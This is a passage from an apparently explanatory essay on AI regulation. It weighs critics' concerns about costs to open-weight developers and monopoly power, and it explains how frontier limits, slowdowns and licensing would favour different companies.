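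AI Central argues that developers of open-weight models would suffer most because they have no central organisation in which to place an evaluator. That is true of loose groups of volunteers, but companies such as DeepSeek have offices and staff. They would still need stronger evidence of safety before release, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after publishing it. That burden is reasonable if the danger is real, but otherwise the rule would protect companies that sell access to closed models from competition.

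Other critics worry more about power than about costs. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason, fears that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of AI and deprive the public of tools to defend itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doubts that Amodei should design it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

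A limit that applies only at the frontier helps the companies behind the leader, whereas a slowdown that fixes everyone's position helps the leader. If the best model has to wait 60 days before it can help with research and weaker models don't, the companies behind get two months to catch up. A common ceiling on perplexity would also stop the leader first. Licensing every model before release would be much better for large companies, since every applicant would bear the cost and the delay, including those whose models are far from the frontier.
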